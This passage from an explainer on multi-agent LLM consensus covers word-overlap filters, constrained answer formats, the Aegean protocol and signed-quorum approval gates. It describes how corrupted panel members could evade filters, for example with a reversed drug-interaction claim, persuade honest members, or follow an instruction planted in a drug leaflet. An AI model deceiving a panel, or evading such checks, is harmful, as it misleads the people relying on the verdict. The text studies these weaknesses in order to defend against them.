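An attacker who knows about the word filter could use the honest members' words to make a different claim. "Drug A raises the level of drug B" and "drug B raises the level of drug A" contain the same words, so the filter cannot distinguish them. Xu and colleagues did not test this attack. Like Self-Anchored Consensus, the filter can reject an honest member whose reason is correct but uncommon.

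### A tighter answer format

Honest members' answers differ less when they have less freedom in how they write. In a small experiment on eight claims, Xu and colleagues compared free text, a form with fixed fields, and answers of at most six words. The form's fields covered the decisive evidence, its relation to the claim, the key quantity, the direction and the scope. Distances are in radians from the centre of the honest group, and in the last two columns 5% of honest submissions may again be rejected.

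| Format | Median honest distance | Median attack distance | Caught by encoder | Caught by word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.43 | 0.67 | 38% | 81% |
| Fixed fields | 0.33 | 0.67 | 50% | 75% |
| Six words or fewer | 0.02 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |

Short answers brought the honest members about twenty times closer together but did not move the attackers. Word overlap on free text still had the highest detection rate. The ranking of the filters is uncertain because there were only 16 attacks per format, and they were cruder than those in the main comparison.

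Six words also leave little room for reasons. The honest answers were almost identical at that length, so a program could compare them without an encoder. Fixed fields may be a better compromise for the pharmacy. If each panellist had to name the drug that causes an interaction and the drug it affects, a program could spot the reversed claim that word overlap misses.

### When a majority dissolves

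An H-CSC certificate includes the round number, so it records what members supported in that round. If they keep reasoning, the majority may change. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three members answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading the others' reasoning, the first member finds an error in its own and changes its answer to 13, which becomes the majority answer. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17, which is wrong.

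Their protocol, Aegean, waits until an agreement is stable. A leader collects the members' answers and reasoning and sends them to everyone, then each member revises its answer. Agreement is stable once at least α members give the same answer in β consecutive rounds. By default, α and β are both 2 in a group of three. In the example, the majority for 13 would need to hold for one more round. The leader doesn't wait for slow members once enough others have answered, and it cancels any work that can no longer affect the result.

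Ruan and colleagues compared Aegean with a system that waits for every member in each round and takes a majority vote at the end. The times in the table are averages for commercial models.

| Test | Accuracy, waiting for all | Accuracy, Aegean | Time, waiting for all | Time, Aegean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 98% | 97% | 49.2 s | 8.0 s |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 60% | 60% | 72.5 s | 26.4 s |
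| IMO, olympiad mathematics | 49.5% | 47% | 543.6 s | 198.8 s |

With models running on the researchers' own hardware, Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster under heavy load. On GSM8K, requiring the majority to last two rounds, instead of stopping at the first majority, raised accuracy from 85% to about 98%. Requiring three or four rounds took even longer and did not improve accuracy further.

Aegean's guarantee that answers never get worse depends on the strong assumption that every member that reads a set of answers will produce one at least as good as the best in the set. Ruan and colleagues tested this by letting Llama 3.1 8B read answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4%, but DeepSeek-R1 had scored 70% before the exchange. Llama therefore read some right answers and still gave wrong ones, which the assumption rules out.

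Aegean also assumes that a faulty member may stop responding but never lies. A corrupted leader could send the others a misleading selection of answers. Even an ordinary corrupted member might produce a stable wrong answer by persuading honest members. In the debates run by Amayuelas and colleagues, the honest members that switched to a wrong answer did not switch back.

### Signed approval before a change takes effect

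*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses signed votes to control automated changes to computer systems, such as deleting old backups. An agent proposes a change and attaches its evidence. The system then selects two, four or seven models to review the proposal, depending on the risk, and gives them different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each reviewer signs a record that links its vote to the proposed change, the evidence and the current state of the system.

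A separate program called the gate makes the change only if the right reviewers signed, their weighted approvals pass a threshold, and no reviewer with a critical role has confidently rejected it. Each vote is tied to the system's state at the time of signing, so an attacker cannot reuse an old approval after that state changes. In the pharmacy, for example, an approval signed before a patient started a new drug would be invalid afterwards.

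He and Yu tested the method on synthetic proposals, including 120 unsafe ones that it reviewed five times each. It approved 0.3% of them, compared with 18.5% for a single model checking its own proposal and 21.0% for a panel of identical models. The comparison with identical models overstates the benefit of diversity, because that panel used only a small, fast model while the mixed panels could also use two stronger ones. Distinct roles also mattered, as the method approved 14.8% of the unsafe proposals when all reviewers had generic instructions.

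These tests had no deliberately corrupted reviewers. In a simulation that made the reviewers' errors fully correlated, unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%, even though every signature was valid.

### What the signatures prove

A valid certificate proves that the holders of certain keys signed a particular decision. This can expose some misconduct. If a panellist signs both "safe" and "unsafe" for the same prescription in the same round, anyone who holds both signatures can prove that it voted twice. But a signature doesn't show that the signer reasoned well or was free from manipulation, because a model that follows an instruction planted in a drug leaflet still signs with its own valid key.

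If privacy rules require the pharmacy to delete the members' texts, an inspector can use an ordinary digest only to confirm an exact copy. Xu and colleagues tested whether the numerical summary of reasons could do more, using 350 later statements about what groups had concluded. At a threshold that rejected 5% of the faithful statements, the summary detected 21% of the altered ones, while an ordinary digest detected none. If the pharmacy keeps the signed texts, the summary adds nothing, because the inspector can calculate it from them.

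Certified verdicts were often wrong by the dataset's labels. In the blind condition of the climate test, H-CSC's original rule committed on 45 of the 50 claims, and 11 of those verdicts contradicted the label, though some labels may go further than the evidence the members saw. Verdicts backed by similar reasons were no more reliable. Of the 37 commitments to reasons, 10 contradicted the label, compared with 1 of the 8 commitments to a verdict alone.

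*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu) proves that no rule based only on votes and signatures can distinguish a correct answer from a shared mistake. If the rule accepts five signatures on "safe", it must accept them whether the drugs are safe or the members all made the same mistake, because the record is identical in both cases. To rule out the mistake, a designer needs something beyond the votes, such as an exact test of the answer, a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a proven limit on how many honest members can err together. For the prescription, the inspector would have to check the drugs against a reliable source that the panel's errors could not have affected.
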